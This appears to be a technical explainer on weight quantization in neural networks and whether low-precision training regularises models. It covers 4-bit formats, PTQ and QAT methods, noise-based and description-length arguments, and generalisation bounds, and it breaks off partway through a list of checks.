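# Quantization and generalisation: whether low-precision weights regularise a network and change what it learns

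## Number formats, rounding, and the three questions to keep apart

Quantization replaces each number in a neural network with the nearest value on a small fixed grid. Most of these numbers are weights, the parameters that training adjusts. The bit width is the number of bits used to store each weight. Developers usually train with 16 or 32 bits per weight. A language model with nine billion parameters takes up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about five gigabytes at 4.5 bits.

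Arithmetic gets faster too. *QATFactory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for training models that will run in 4 bits, lists the peak speed of NVIDIA's B200 chip as 4.5 thousand trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format BF16, 9 thousand trillion in 8-bit floating point (FP8) and 18 thousand trillion in 4-bit floating point (FP4). These speedups explain why quantization is so common, but they don't show how rounding affects a network. Some researchers hold that rounding during training helps a model on new data. Others ask whether a network trained in low precision learns something different. People who download a rounded copy of a finished model tend to assume that it behaves like the original. Judging any of these ideas requires knowing which numbers are rounded and when.

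### Rounding by hand

A uniform quantizer has evenly spaced grid values. It divides a weight by the bin width δ (the distance between neighbouring grid values), rounds the result to the nearest integer, clips integers that fall outside the permitted range, and multiplies by δ again:

ŵ = δ × clip(round(w / δ), −L, L)

Here w is the original weight, ŵ is the quantized weight, and L is the highest level. Many papers call δ the scale. *ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes symmetric min-max quantization as the prevalent choice for weights at four bits and above. This method sets the scale from the largest absolute weight: δ = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1) for N bits. The denominator is L, which is 7 at four bits.

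For the weights 0.37, −0.12, 0.05 and −0.81, the largest magnitude is 0.81, so δ = 0.81 / 7 ≈ 0.1157. The rounding error in the table is the quantized weight minus the original.

| Original weight | Divided by δ | Level | Quantized weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 3.20 | 3 | 0.347 | −0.023 |
| −0.12 | −1.04 | −1 | −0.116 | +0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | −0.050 |
| −0.81 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.81 | 0 |

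With only the levels −1, 0 and 1, the same rule sets δ to 0.81. Every weight smaller than 0.405 in magnitude then rounds to zero, which leaves only the last of the four nonzero. Three-level weights are called ternary, and each carries about 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of three.

That loss is partly due to the rule. Liu and colleagues also describe a common ternary method that zeroes only the weights whose magnitude is below 0.7 times the average, and sets the rest to their own average magnitude, keeping their signs. The threshold here is 0.236, and the four weights become 0.59, 0, 0 and −0.59. Two weights stay nonzero, but both have a large error. The same paper reports that plain min-max scaling makes performance collapse at two or three bits, so a bad result at very low bit widths may be due more to the quantizer than to the number of bits.

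Clipping had no effect in the table because the largest weight was exactly at the end of the grid. With a smaller δ of 0.06, the small weights round to nearly their original values, at 0.36, −0.12 and 0.06, but −0.81 is clipped to −0.42.

### Shared scales and the 4-bit formats

One large weight can make the grid too coarse for its neighbours. Practical formats therefore divide each weight matrix into small groups, each with its own scale. If −0.81 belonged to a different group, the other three weights would have a δ of 0.053, and 0.05 would round to 0.053 instead of 0. Storing an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

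MXFP4 and NVFP4, the two formats with direct support in recent NVIDIA chips, share an uneven grid called E2M1, named for its two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. A sign bit brings the total to four. The grid's values are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, so the bin width grows from 0.5 near zero to 2 at the top. With a scale of 1/8, the four example weights become 0.375, −0.125, 0.0625 and −0.75. The smallest weight no longer rounds to zero and the largest has the worst error, the reverse of the even grid's result. MXFP4 allows only powers of two as scales, while NVFP4 has finer scales and smaller groups. Xu and colleagues note that MXFP4's coarser scales can make a model's quality harder to preserve.

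Q4_K is a format from llama.cpp, a program many people use to run models on their own computers. It stores an offset along with each scale, so the grid need not be centred on zero. Q4_K_M files store most matrices in Q4_K and some of the more sensitive ones in a 6-bit format, so they average somewhat more than 4.5 bits per weight. Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced NF4 in 2023 for fine-tuning large models on small hardware. It spaces its sixteen levels to match a bell curve, since trained weights tend to cluster around zero in roughly that shape.

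| Format | Grid | Weights per scale | Scale | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 16 uneven levels, densest near zero | 64 | 32-bit, or 8-bit after a second round of quantization | about 4.1 with 8-bit scales |
| MXFP4 | E2M1 | 32 | 8-bit power of two | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | E2M1 | 16 | 8-bit floating point, plus one scale per matrix | 4.5 |
| Q4_K | 16 even levels with an offset | 32 | 6-bit scale and offset, rescaled per 256 weights | 4.5 |

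### Why activations are harder to round

Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes from each input. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, so software can round them once, using a slow method if necessary. It has to round activations while the network runs, usually with scales that it also computes at that point. Under W4A16, the rounding error in the weights is the same for every input. Under W4A4, as Xu and colleagues point out, error enters both sides of every matrix multiplication.

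The distribution of the activations also affects how much information rounding removes. The E2M1 grid rounds values below 0.25 to zero, so if a group's largest value is scaled to 6, every value smaller than 1/24 of that maximum becomes zero. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that 27.6% of the inputs to the output projection of Mamba blocks (an alternative to the attention layers of a standard transformer) fell below this limit, and NVIDIA's engineers decided against 4-bit activations there. Inputs to the second layer of the model's expert sub-networks did not have this problem, because 90 to 99% of them were exactly zero before rounding.

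### Rounding a finished model

Post-training quantization (PTQ) quantizes a trained model without retraining it on its task. The simplest version, round-to-nearest, applies the formula above to each weight separately. More careful methods first run a small calibration set of text through the model and record the inputs to each layer.

GPTQ uses those inputs to keep each layer's output, rather than each weight, close to its original value. It minimises ‖X(W − Ŵ)ᵀ‖², where X holds the calibration inputs, W the layer's original weights and Ŵ the quantized ones. As *QuantForge* (2026) explains, the method rounds the matrix column by column, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to offset the error. AWQ uses the size of the activations to find the channels that matter most. It multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding, so that they lose less precision, and divides the matching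 inputs by the same factor.

Neither refinement guarantees a better model. Xu and colleagues quantized Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to W4A4 and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks. The BF16 original scored 71.7. In MXFP4, GPTQ scored higher than round-to-nearest (56.4 against 44.3), but in NVFP4 it scored lower (63.3 against 65.4). A score for "the 4-bit version" of a model means little unless you know the build, meaning the particular copy with its method and options.

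### Training with the rounding switched on

Quantization-aware training (QAT) rounds the weights during training. The software keeps a full-precision copy of each weight, called a latent weight. At each step it rounds the latent weights, runs the network with the rounded values and computes the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce. Updating the latent weights then requires the gradient, which gives the direction to move each one.

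A small change in a latent weight almost never changes the rounded weight, so the true derivative of the rounding step is zero nearly everywhere and training would stall. The straight-through estimator avoids this by computing the gradient at the rounded weights and applying it unchanged to the latent weights. Many versions, including that of Liu and colleagues, set the gradient to zero for weights outside the clipping range.

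Small updates accumulate in a weight's latent value before they change the weight the network uses. Suppose each update raises the latent value of the first weight in the hand example by 0.01 while δ stays at 0.1157. At 0.38, 0.39 and 0.40, the network still computes with 0.347. At 0.41, the latent value has passed the midpoint between two levels, and the network's weight jumps to 0.463.

Large developers use the same scheme. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the optimizer keeps 32-bit master weights, the software rounds them to MXFP4 and converts the result losslessly to FP8 for the multiplications, and the gradients pass directly to the 32-bit copy. Pretraining in native 4-bit arithmetic differs because the hardware multiplies 4-bit numbers directly instead of simulating them.

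QAT usually starts from a model that has already had most of its training. With a model of 125 million parameters and a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), Liu and colleagues got the best accuracy from about 90% ordinary training followed by 10% QAT. Li, Ma and Cui (2026) argue in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* that the extra training isn't the only reason QAT helps. Ordinary fine-tuning can keep improving the unrounded model without reducing the damage from rounding, whereas QAT measures the loss at the rounded weights that will be used. A fair test compares QAT with the same amount of extra training in full precision, followed by PTQ.

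### What developers release now

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card illustrates current practice. The open-weight model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, went through QAT "from the SFT stage onward", with weights in MXFP4 and activations in the related 8-bit format MXFP8. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the stage in which a model learns from example answers. DeepSeek-V4 also introduces QAT after pretraining, and uses 4-bit weights for its experts, the sub-networks among which a mixture-of-experts model divides its work. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes QAT for Q4_0, an older llama.cpp format, and for a phone format that combines 2-bit and 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations.

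Other developers round the weights after training. NVIDIA chose PTQ for the NVFP4 experts of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and the official 4-bit Qwen checkpoints in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) were quantized with GPTQ, using one scale for every 128 weights. Few of these models are 4-bit throughout. According to the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), the 4-bit conversion of both OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking excludes attention, the embeddings, the output head and the router that picks the experts.

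### Generalisation, regularisers and perplexity

Generalisation is a model's ability to do well on data it did not see in training. The generalisation gap is the loss on this test data minus the loss on the training data. The gap can shrink even when a model gets worse on test data. In *QGen*, AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues (2024) trained small image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset and averaged 243 runs at each precision. The 32-bit networks had a training loss of 0.103 and a test loss of 0.405, a gap of 0.302. The 2-bit networks had a training loss of 0.222 and a test loss of 0.446, a gap of 0.224. The 2-bit networks did worse on both sets of data, but their gap was smaller because their loss increased more on the training data.

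A regulariser is anything in training that favours simpler or more stable solutions over a closer fit to the training data. Explicit regularisers are terms added to the loss, such as a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Implicit regularisers are part of the training procedure itself, such as early stopping or noise. AskariHemmat and colleagues argue that QAT regularises a network because rounding error acts like noise on the weights.

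The usual measure for language models is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. An average loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity on unseen text measures generalisation. Because it is based on an average, it can barely change even when individual answers do.

### Three questions

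To test whether rounding during training improves results on unseen data, researchers can train the same network on the same data with and without rounding, then compare the losses on new data. Testing a rounded copy of a finished model doesn't answer this question, because the model was trained without rounding. A higher score after QAT isn't enough on its own either. Xu and colleagues applied their version of QAT, in which the original model serves as teacher, to the 230-billion-parameter MiniMax M2.7. The 4-bit result averaged 69.1 on four benchmarks, against 66.9 for the 8-bit original. But the 4-bit model had also received extra training, and the comparison didn't include an 8-bit model with the same extra training.

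To tell whether low-precision training changes what a network learns, we have to compare which facts and skills networks acquire with and without it. Equal test losses are not enough, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes about different things. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 offer limited evidence on this question, because a language model picks up most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, and their QAT began only after that stage.

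One question is whether a rounded copy behaves like its original. Answering it requires comparing the two models answer by answer, because gains on some test items can cancel losses on others. Each such change is called a flip. Two models with identical accuracy can also differ in other ways. In the Nemotron 3.5 tests, a build with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations matched the accuracy of an 8-bit build on all six benchmarks, but its outputs were longer on every one, by 27% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld. Even if a copy did behave like its original, this wouldn't show that rounding helps a network learn, because the network did all its learning before it was rounded.

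## Why rounding might improve generalisation: the noise argument and the bit-counting argument

Two arguments suggest that training with rounding should help a network perform better on new data. The noise argument is that rounding error disturbs the weights throughout training, so training ends at a solution that tolerates small disturbances. According to the bit-counting argument, a network that fits into fewer bits has less room to memorise its training data. The mathematics behind both arguments is sound, but people often conclude more from it than it proves.

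### Rounding error as noise

The noise argument goes back to BinaryConnect, a 2015 method for training networks whose weights are all −1 or +1. Its inventors, Matthieu Courbariaux and colleagues, suggested that noisy weights act as a regulariser. Later papers often used this argument, without a derivation, to explain an unexpected gain in accuracy. *QReg* (AskariHemmat, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2022) supplied a derivation, which *QGen* (AskariHemmat and colleagues, 2024) revised. *QReg* assumes that rounding errors follow a bell curve, whereas *QGen* assumes that all errors of up to half a bin width in either direction are equally likely, which suits an evenly spaced grid better.

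Under the 2024 assumption, the average error is zero and its variance (the average squared error) is δ²/12, where δ is the bin width. The four weights in the earlier hand example had a bin width of 0.1157, so their root mean square error should be 0.1157/√12, or about 0.033. It was actually 0.028.

Let ŷ be the network's output, y the correct answer, w the weights and Δ the rounding errors. For small errors, the output changes roughly in proportion to them:

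ŷ(w + Δ) ≈ ŷ(w) + Δ·∇ŷ(w)

Here ∇ŷ is the output gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Putting this into the squared-error loss and multiplying out gives three terms:

(ŷ + Δ·∇ŷ − y)² = (ŷ − y)² + 2(ŷ − y)(Δ·∇ŷ) + (Δ·∇ŷ)²

The middle term averages to zero if the errors have a mean of zero and are unrelated to the gradient. What remains is the original loss plus the average of (Δ·∇ŷ)². If the errors in different weights are also unrelated to each other, this extra term equals

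(δ²/12) × ‖∇ŷ‖²

where ‖∇ŷ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. The extra term is large when small changes in the weights alter the output a lot. Minimising the rounded loss should therefore steer training away from such weights.

The penalty grows with the square of the bin width. Under min-max scaling, going from 8 bits to 4 makes the bins about 18 times as wide and multiplies the penalty by about 330. AskariHemmat and colleagues conclude that developers should tune the bit width as they would the strength of any other regulariser.

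### Two models small enough to check

In a linear model, ŷ = w·x, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input x. With a fixed bin width δ, the penalty is (δ²/12)‖x‖², which doesn't depend on the weights. Adding it to the loss doesn't change which weights are best, so rounding has no regularising effect.

That result depends on δ staying fixed. Under min-max scaling, δ is proportional to the largest weight, so the penalty is smaller for models whose largest weight is small. Unlike noise on the weights, noise of variance σ² on each entry of x adds σ²‖w‖² to the average loss, which is a penalty on the squared size of the weights. To the extent that rounding errors behave like noise, rounding a linear layer's activations could therefore regularise it where rounding its weights could not.

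*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the linear case more fully and also finds drawbacks to rounding. It covers training that rounds the data, labels, weights, activations and gradients at random, without bias in either direction. Zhang, Tang and colleagues proved that rounding adds an error of its own and lowers the effective number of training examples. Integer-like rounding, whose errors don't depend on the size of the number, also lowers the effective number of parameters in their upper bounds. Floating-point rounding, whose errors grow with the number, leaves it roughly unchanged. However, training in this analysis uses each example only once, so a regulariser has little memorisation to prevent.

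The noise argument works better for a model that multiplies two weights, ŷ = a·b·x. The output changes at rate bx when a changes and at rate ax when b changes, so the penalty is

(δ²/12)(a² + b²)x²

Many pairs of weights have the product 1. For a = 1 and b = 1, the sum a² + b² is 2. For a = 4 and b = 0.25, it is 16.06, about eight times as much, because an error in b gets multiplied by 4. Noise in the weights therefore favours the balanced pair. This doesn't depend on the first-order approximation, because for independent noise the exact calculation adds only (δ²/12)²x², which is the same for every pair.

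However, both pairs compute the same function. Moving from (4, 0.25) to (1, 1) makes the model more tolerant of rounding without changing its predictions on new data.

Predictions change only if training can also adjust the product, c = ab. Among all pairs with that product, the smallest a² + b² is 2|c|. Once a and b are balanced, the penalty is therefore (δ²/6)|c|x², which pulls c towards zero. If the data follow y = x, the best compromise is c = 1 − δ²/12, or about 0.979 for a bin width of 0.5. In a larger model that sums many such products, one per input, a penalty on the absolute values tends to remove weak connections altogether. Removing them could help on new data if they had mostly fitted chance patterns in the training set, but it would do harm if they carried real information.

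### Where the noise model breaks down

Ordinary rounding is deterministic, so the same weight always produces the same error, and the size of that error depends on the weight's distance from the nearest grid value. With a bin width of 0.25, the numbers 4, 0.25 and 1 are all grid values, so rounding leaves both pairs in the product model unchanged and the eightfold difference in their penalties disappears. The noise model averages over many possible positions of the weights, while a network in training has only one position at a time.

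Some methods round at random. A weight that lies 30% of the way from one grid value to the next rounds up 30% of the time and down 70% of the time, so the average result equals the original weight. Kwun, Morwani and colleagues (2025) derived the effect on the loss in *LOTION*. For a weight a fraction f of the way across a bin of width δ, the rounding error has variance δ²f(1 − f), which is zero on a grid value and δ²/4 in the middle of the bin. The average loss gains a penalty equal to half the sum, over all weights, of this variance times the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends as that weight changes.

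Because the variance depends on where a weight lies between grid values, even a linear model with a fixed grid now has a penalty that varies with its weights. This penalty pulls each weight towards a nearby grid value, most strongly where the loss is steeply curved. It makes the network easier to round, but there is no particular reason to expect a grid value to predict new data better than the values beside it.

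Random rounding can also harm training. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) proves that when every weight update is rounded at random, gradient descent on average minimises a modified loss with an extra term for rounding error. When the grid is coarse, this term may dominate and training may stall.

The first-order expansion also leaves out a term of the same order in δ as the penalty it keeps. The missing term multiplies the current prediction error, ŷ − y, by the curvature of the output, so it becomes negligible only once the network fits its training data closely. Kwun and colleagues deliberately drop the corresponding term because it could make the penalty negative.

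At very low bit widths the errors are too large for any such expansion. If both weights in the product model are 0.37 and the input is 1, the output is 0.137. At 4 bits, with the bin width from the hand example, each weight rounds to 0.347. The expansion gives an output of 0.1200, close to the true value of 0.1205. With only three levels and a bin width of 0.81, both weights round to zero. The expansion then gives −0.137, but the true output is 0. The errors also don't resemble independent noise, since each small weight's error is exactly minus the weight, so rounding at this level works more like deleting connections than adding noise to them.

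### What the straight-through estimator follows

A penalty in the loss affects training only through its gradient. If rounding errors were independent of the weights, the straight-through estimator would include that gradient on average, because the average gradient at the rounded weights would equal the gradient of the average loss, which contains the penalty. Real rounding errors depend on the weights, so this equality does not hold.

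In the product model, suppose the data follow y = x, δ is 0.25, and the latent weights are 4.03 and 0.27. The network rounds these weights to 4 and 0.25, which fit the data perfectly, so the estimator's gradient is zero and training stops. Independent noise would keep pushing the larger weight down towards the balanced pair, but deterministic rounding does not.

Kwun and colleagues proved a related result for random rounding. When the loss is quadratic in the weights, the average gradient at the randomly rounded points equals the gradient at the unrounded weights. This average lacks the pull towards the grid because the estimator leaves out how the rounding error changes as a weight moves. Their method, LOTION, therefore adds the penalty to the loss explicitly and trains in full precision. They compared it with QAT and PTQ, and ran the final test of each method with 4-bit integer weights.

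| Validation loss after 4-bit rounding | PTQ | QAT | LOTION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 12,000 weights | 0.206 | 0.792 | 0.140 |
| Language model, 150 million parameters | 3.864 | 3.315 | 3.276 |
| Language model, 300 million parameters | 3.606 | 3.223 | 3.103 |

QAT did much worse than rounding the ideal weights in the regression problem but much better than PTQ on the language models, so the quadratic case is a poor guide to transformers. Kwun and colleagues also tuned the strength of the penalty for the language models instead of using the value from the theory. Every loss in the table is for a rounded network, so the comparison shows which method best prepares weights for rounding, but not whether any of them beats an unrounded network on new data.

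### QAT as a search for good grid values

A rival account treats QAT as constrained optimisation rather than noise, with the aim of finding the lowest training loss among networks whose weights all lie on the grid. *ProxQuant* (Bai, Wang and Liberty, 2018) showed that the straight-through estimator is equivalent to lazy projection, a known method for such problems. The latent weights add up all the gradients so far, and rounding projects the total onto the nearest grid point each time the network uses its weights.

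Projection is the extreme case of a gentler operation, the proximal step. Given a weight w, a proximal step chooses the value v that minimises

½(v − w)² + λR(v)

where R(v) is the distance from v to the nearest grid value and λ sets the strength of the pull. On a grid of −1 and +1, a weight of 0.7 moves to 0.8 when λ is 0.1. When λ is 0.3 or more, it moves all the way to 1. The straight-through estimator corresponds to an infinite λ. ProxQuant starts with a small λ and increases it steadily, so training begins close to full precision and ends on the grid. In tests on image classifiers and older language models, it beat the best existing methods for two-valued weights and roughly matched them for finer grids.

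Bai and colleagues also found a case where the straight-through estimator has to fail. In it, x can only be −1 or 1, and the two functions to minimise are |x + 0.5| − 0.5 and |x − 0.5| − 0.5. The first is lowest at −1 and the second at 1, but their slopes are identical at both points. A method that uses only those slopes must treat the functions alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

Even when the estimator finds the best grid point, it may not stay there. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) gives an example with two weights that round to the integers q₁ and q₂, and the loss ½(q₁ − 0.7)² + ½(4q₁ − q₂ − 2)². The lowest loss, 0.045, is at q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 2. The gradient for the first weight is still 0.3 there, so its latent value drifts down until it crosses 0.5 and q₁ becomes 0. The best value of q₂ is now −2 instead of 2, so the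 second weight starts moving down, until q₁ returns to 1. These oscillations add noise to training, but their direction depends on how the weights interact, so they have little in common with the independent noise in the earlier derivation.

*PARQ* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces ProxQuant's W-shaped penalty with a convex one, which has no hills between grid values for a weight to get stuck behind. The penalty is made of straight segments that meet at the grid values. A weight can settle between grid values only if the loss gradient exactly equals one of a few specific numbers, but it can settle on a grid value for a whole range of gradients. Most weights therefore end up on the grid. PARQ's rounding starts soft and hardens during training, and the straight-through estimator is the limit of this process.

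*Quantization through Piecewise-Affine Regularization* (2025) extends the theory by proving that a high proportion of the weights lie on grid values at every critical point, meaning any point where training could settle. The guaranteed proportion rises with the number of parameters per training example. *Economical Jet Taggers* (2025) tested PARQ on classifiers for particle-physics data and found that it made training more stable than the straight-through estimator did and performed slightly better.

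In these papers, "regulariser" means a penalty on weights that are off the grid, but in the noise argument it means a preference for less sensitive networks. A method can have the first property without the second, so a proof that QAT amounts to regularised optimisation doesn't show that it improves generalisation. Under the proximal account, QAT could still improve generalisation because a grid contains far fewer networks than full precision does.

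### Counting the networks that fit in a file

The intuition comes from Jorma Rissanen's 1978 minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the model that minimises the total bits needed to write down both the model and the data with the model's help. A model that has found a real pattern can shorten the description of the data without needing the long description of its own that a memorising model needs.

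The step from short descriptions to a guarantee about new data takes only a little probability theory. Take one network that somebody fixed before seeing the training data, and let B be the range of the loss, its highest possible value minus its lowest. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the network's average loss on n independent samples is more than t below its true average is at most exp(−2nt²/B²). A file of L bits can describe at most 2^L networks. Adding up the chances for all of them gives at most 2^L × exp(−2nt²/B²). Setting this total equal to a small probability ε and solving for t gives

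generalisation gap ≤ B × √((L ln 2 + ln(1/ε)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − ε, the bound holds for all 2^L networks at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects.

For a network with 100 million parameters at 4 bits each, L is 400 million. With 2 billion samples, the bound is about 0.26 of the loss range. At 16 bits per parameter it is about 0.53, and for ternary weights about 0.17. The choice of ε hardly affects the bound, because at ε = 1% the ln(1/ε) term is 4.6, while the term for the 4-bit file is 277 million. Because of the square root, cutting the bits to a quarter only halves the bound. Reducing the 4-bit bound to 0.05 would take about 55 billion samples.

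Researchers can tighten the bound with a code that gives some networks shorter descriptions than others, if they fix the code before seeing the data. L is then the length of the chosen network's description, plus a few bits to mark where it ends. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a spread of similarly good networks. Because any network in the spread will do, its description needs less precision. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the spread is from a distribution chosen in advance, then replaces L. A flat minimum permits a wide spread and therefore a short description, which links this argument to the noise argument.

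### A short description is not a cause

Suppose a developer saves a 4-bit network in a 16-bit format without changing any weight. The network's predictions and true generalisation gap stay the same, but counting 16 bits per weight instead of 4 raises the bound from 0.26 to 0.53. The bound is an upper limit on the gap that depends on how efficiently the network is described, so reducing the bound doesn't necessarily reduce the gap.

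The bound also doesn't depend on how the network was produced. If QAT and PTQ produce files of the same size with the same training loss, both networks get the same guarantee, even though only QAT trains with rounding. A smaller file doesn't always improve the guarantee, because the ceiling on test loss is the training loss plus the bound on the gap. In the example above, going from 4 bits to 2 lowers the bound on the gap by about 0.08 of the loss range, so the guarantee gets worse if the training loss rises by more than that.

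Work on image classifiers suggests that much of a network's compressibility comes from its data. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained networks whose weights were all set by a small group of adjustable numbers through a fixed random projection. They then rounded those numbers to a learned grid and used fewer bits for the more common values. The resulting upper bound on test error was 11.6% for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 58.2% for CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90%. For the thousand classes of ImageNet it was 93.5%, only slightly better than guessing. When the researchers shuffled the pixels in the images, leaving less structure for a network to find, the same method compressed the networks less and the bounds got worse.

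A guarantee for a compressed network may not carry over to the original. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, point out that there is no general bound on the difference between the two. Their method bounds the error of the original network without compression or rounding. It divides the input space into regions and uses the number of samples in each region to calculate the bound. They tested 30 ImageNet models with up to 600 million parameters and obtained a meaningful bound for every one. For a large vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2, the bound was 0.3, which is far tighter than the ImageNet bound from compression.

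### Bounds for language models

Language models raise two extra problems. The loss on a token has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero, and neighbouring tokens aren't independent samples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) solves the first by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 10% share, the loss range is about 18.8 bits per token. A bound of 0.26 of the range would then allow a gap of about 4.9 bits, compared with a loss of 15.6 bits for pure guessing.

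Lotfi and colleagues solved the second problem by counting whole documents as samples. That made n much smaller, so the models had to be extremely compressible. To achieve this, they trained compressed versions of GPT-2, the largest with more than 800 million parameters, in a restricted form similar to that of the image classifiers. This gave the first meaningful bounds for language-model pretraining, but the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text and so weren't useful in practice.

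Later the same year, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count individual tokens as data points. This let them obtain meaningful bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens and ordinary PTQ copies of Meta's LLaMA models, rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits. Both the token count and the low precision matter in the simple formula, which gives a bound of about 0.20 of the loss range for 70 billion parameters at 2 bits each with that many tokens, against 0.57 at 16 bits. All these models were trained without rounding, so the bounds can't be evidence that rounding during training helps.

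The token-level bound also covers a narrower kind of generalisation, because it limits the average loss on newly drawn next tokens for the contexts in the training text, but not for new contexts. However, Lotfi and colleagues estimated this average loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that it closely tracked the models' accuracy and perplexity on other datasets.

By July 2026, rounding was no longer the best way to obtain these guarantees. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model by its training instead of its weights. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model selects among them so that the selected texts follow the teacher's distribution. The student then trains on the selected texts. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the same random seed can generate the same candidates, so the description only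 has to record the teacher's choices. Each choice takes few bits to record when the student and teacher make similar predictions.

The length of this description doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, it came to about one bit per parameter. For models with billions of parameters, the bounds were tighter than those from 4-bit PTQ, even assuming the 4-bit rounding caused no error. The bounds also got tighter as the models grew, and larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones at equal loss.

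An example from Qiu and colleagues weakens the case for treating bit width as a measure of what a network has learned. A network with billions of parameters that trains on only a few examples learns very little, so a short description of it must exist. Rounding can't produce that description, because each of the billions of weights still needs some bits. Halving the bit width halves the file size regardless of how much the network has learned.

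### Bounds for the rounding step itself

Post-training quantization can itself overfit. With too little calibration text, GPTQ (also called OPTQ) can fit accidental patterns in that text and do worse on other inputs. This overfitting could explain why GPTQ scored lower than round-to-nearest in the NVFP4 test of Qwen3.5-9B, although the scores alone can't confirm it.

George and Saab (2026), in *Generalization Behavior of OPTQ and the Role of Regularization*, proved limits on the damage. OPTQ has a setting, λ, that penalises rounded weights for moving far from the originals. Let m be the number of calibration inputs, N the number of weights that feed one output, and R the greatest length of an input vector. If λ is greater than 2R² ln(N/ε), then with probability at least 1 − ε

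error on new inputs ≤ K × (calibration error + (λ/m)‖ŵ − w‖²)

where K = 1 / (1 − √(2R² ln(N/ε)/λ)). Both errors are average squared differences between the layer's original and rounded outputs. With λ at four times its minimum, K is 2. Without the λ term no such guarantee is possible, because the calibration set may contain no inputs at all in some direction, and OPTQ could then make large errors in that direction without raising its calibration error.

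This result assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. George and Saab also proved a bound for inputs from any source, using a version of OPTQ that rounds at random. If λ is large enough, the expected error is at most a constant factor worse than the typical error of round-to-nearest. In both results, generalising well means staying close to the original model on new inputs, so neither gives reason to expect the rounded copy to outperform it.

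The theory also suggests larger values of λ than developers have used. George and Saab's rule sets λ at 100 times the value GPTQ's inventors recommended when the calibration set has as many inputs as the layer has input dimensions, and the ratio is higher with fewer inputs. In their tests on synthetic data with 64 dimensions, the older settings could produce large errors on new inputs when calibration samples were scarce, and the new rule reduced these errors substantially. With plenty of samples, it matched the older settings.

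## How to tell whether a better score comes from regularisation

Researchers first credited rounding with regularising networks because of measured error rates. In *BinaryConnect*, Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015) tested two ways of rounding the weights of image classifiers to −1 or +1. One takes the sign of each latent weight. The other rounds at random, so a latent weight of 0.4 becomes +1 in 70% of steps and −1 in 30%. Random rounding to two values adds far more noise than 4-bit rounding.

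| Test error | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 1.30% | 10.64% | 2.44% |
| Binary weights, by sign | 1.29% | 9.90% | 2.30% |
| Binary weights, at random | 1.18% | 8.27% | 2.15% |
| Dropout | 1.01% | not tested | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, binary weights raised the training loss and lowered the error on held-out images, as a regulariser should. The evidence is weaker on MNIST, where Courbariaux and colleagues trained each network six times. Setting each weight by its sign gave a lead of only 0.01 points, much less than the 0.08-point variation between runs. Setting the weights randomly gave a clearer lead, but dropout, an ordinary regulariser that switches off a random half of the units at each step, did better than both.

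The CIFAR-10 networks were trained without data augmentation (adding shifted or flipped copies of the images), which the paper calls a potential "game changer" for that dataset. The method also clips latent weights to the range from −1 to 1, another common way to regularise, and no comparison network had the clipping alone. The random version used its full-precision latent weights at test time, so its result isn't for a low-precision network, though it is good evidence that heavy noise during training can help a network with few other regularisers.

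### Six checks

A quantized network can beat its full-precision baseline for several reasons. These checks help to separate regularisation from the others:

1. Compare test error as well as the generalisation gap. The gap shrinks whenever the training loss rises by more than the test loss.
2. Give both networks the same training. They need the same starting weights and the same number of steps. If the quantized network learns from a teacher model (distillation), the baseline should too.
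3. Tune the baseline's ordinary regularisers, such as weight decay, dropout, data augmentation and early stopping. Otherwise rounding may only be making up for a bad setting.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds, since two runs of the same recipe rarely end with the same score.
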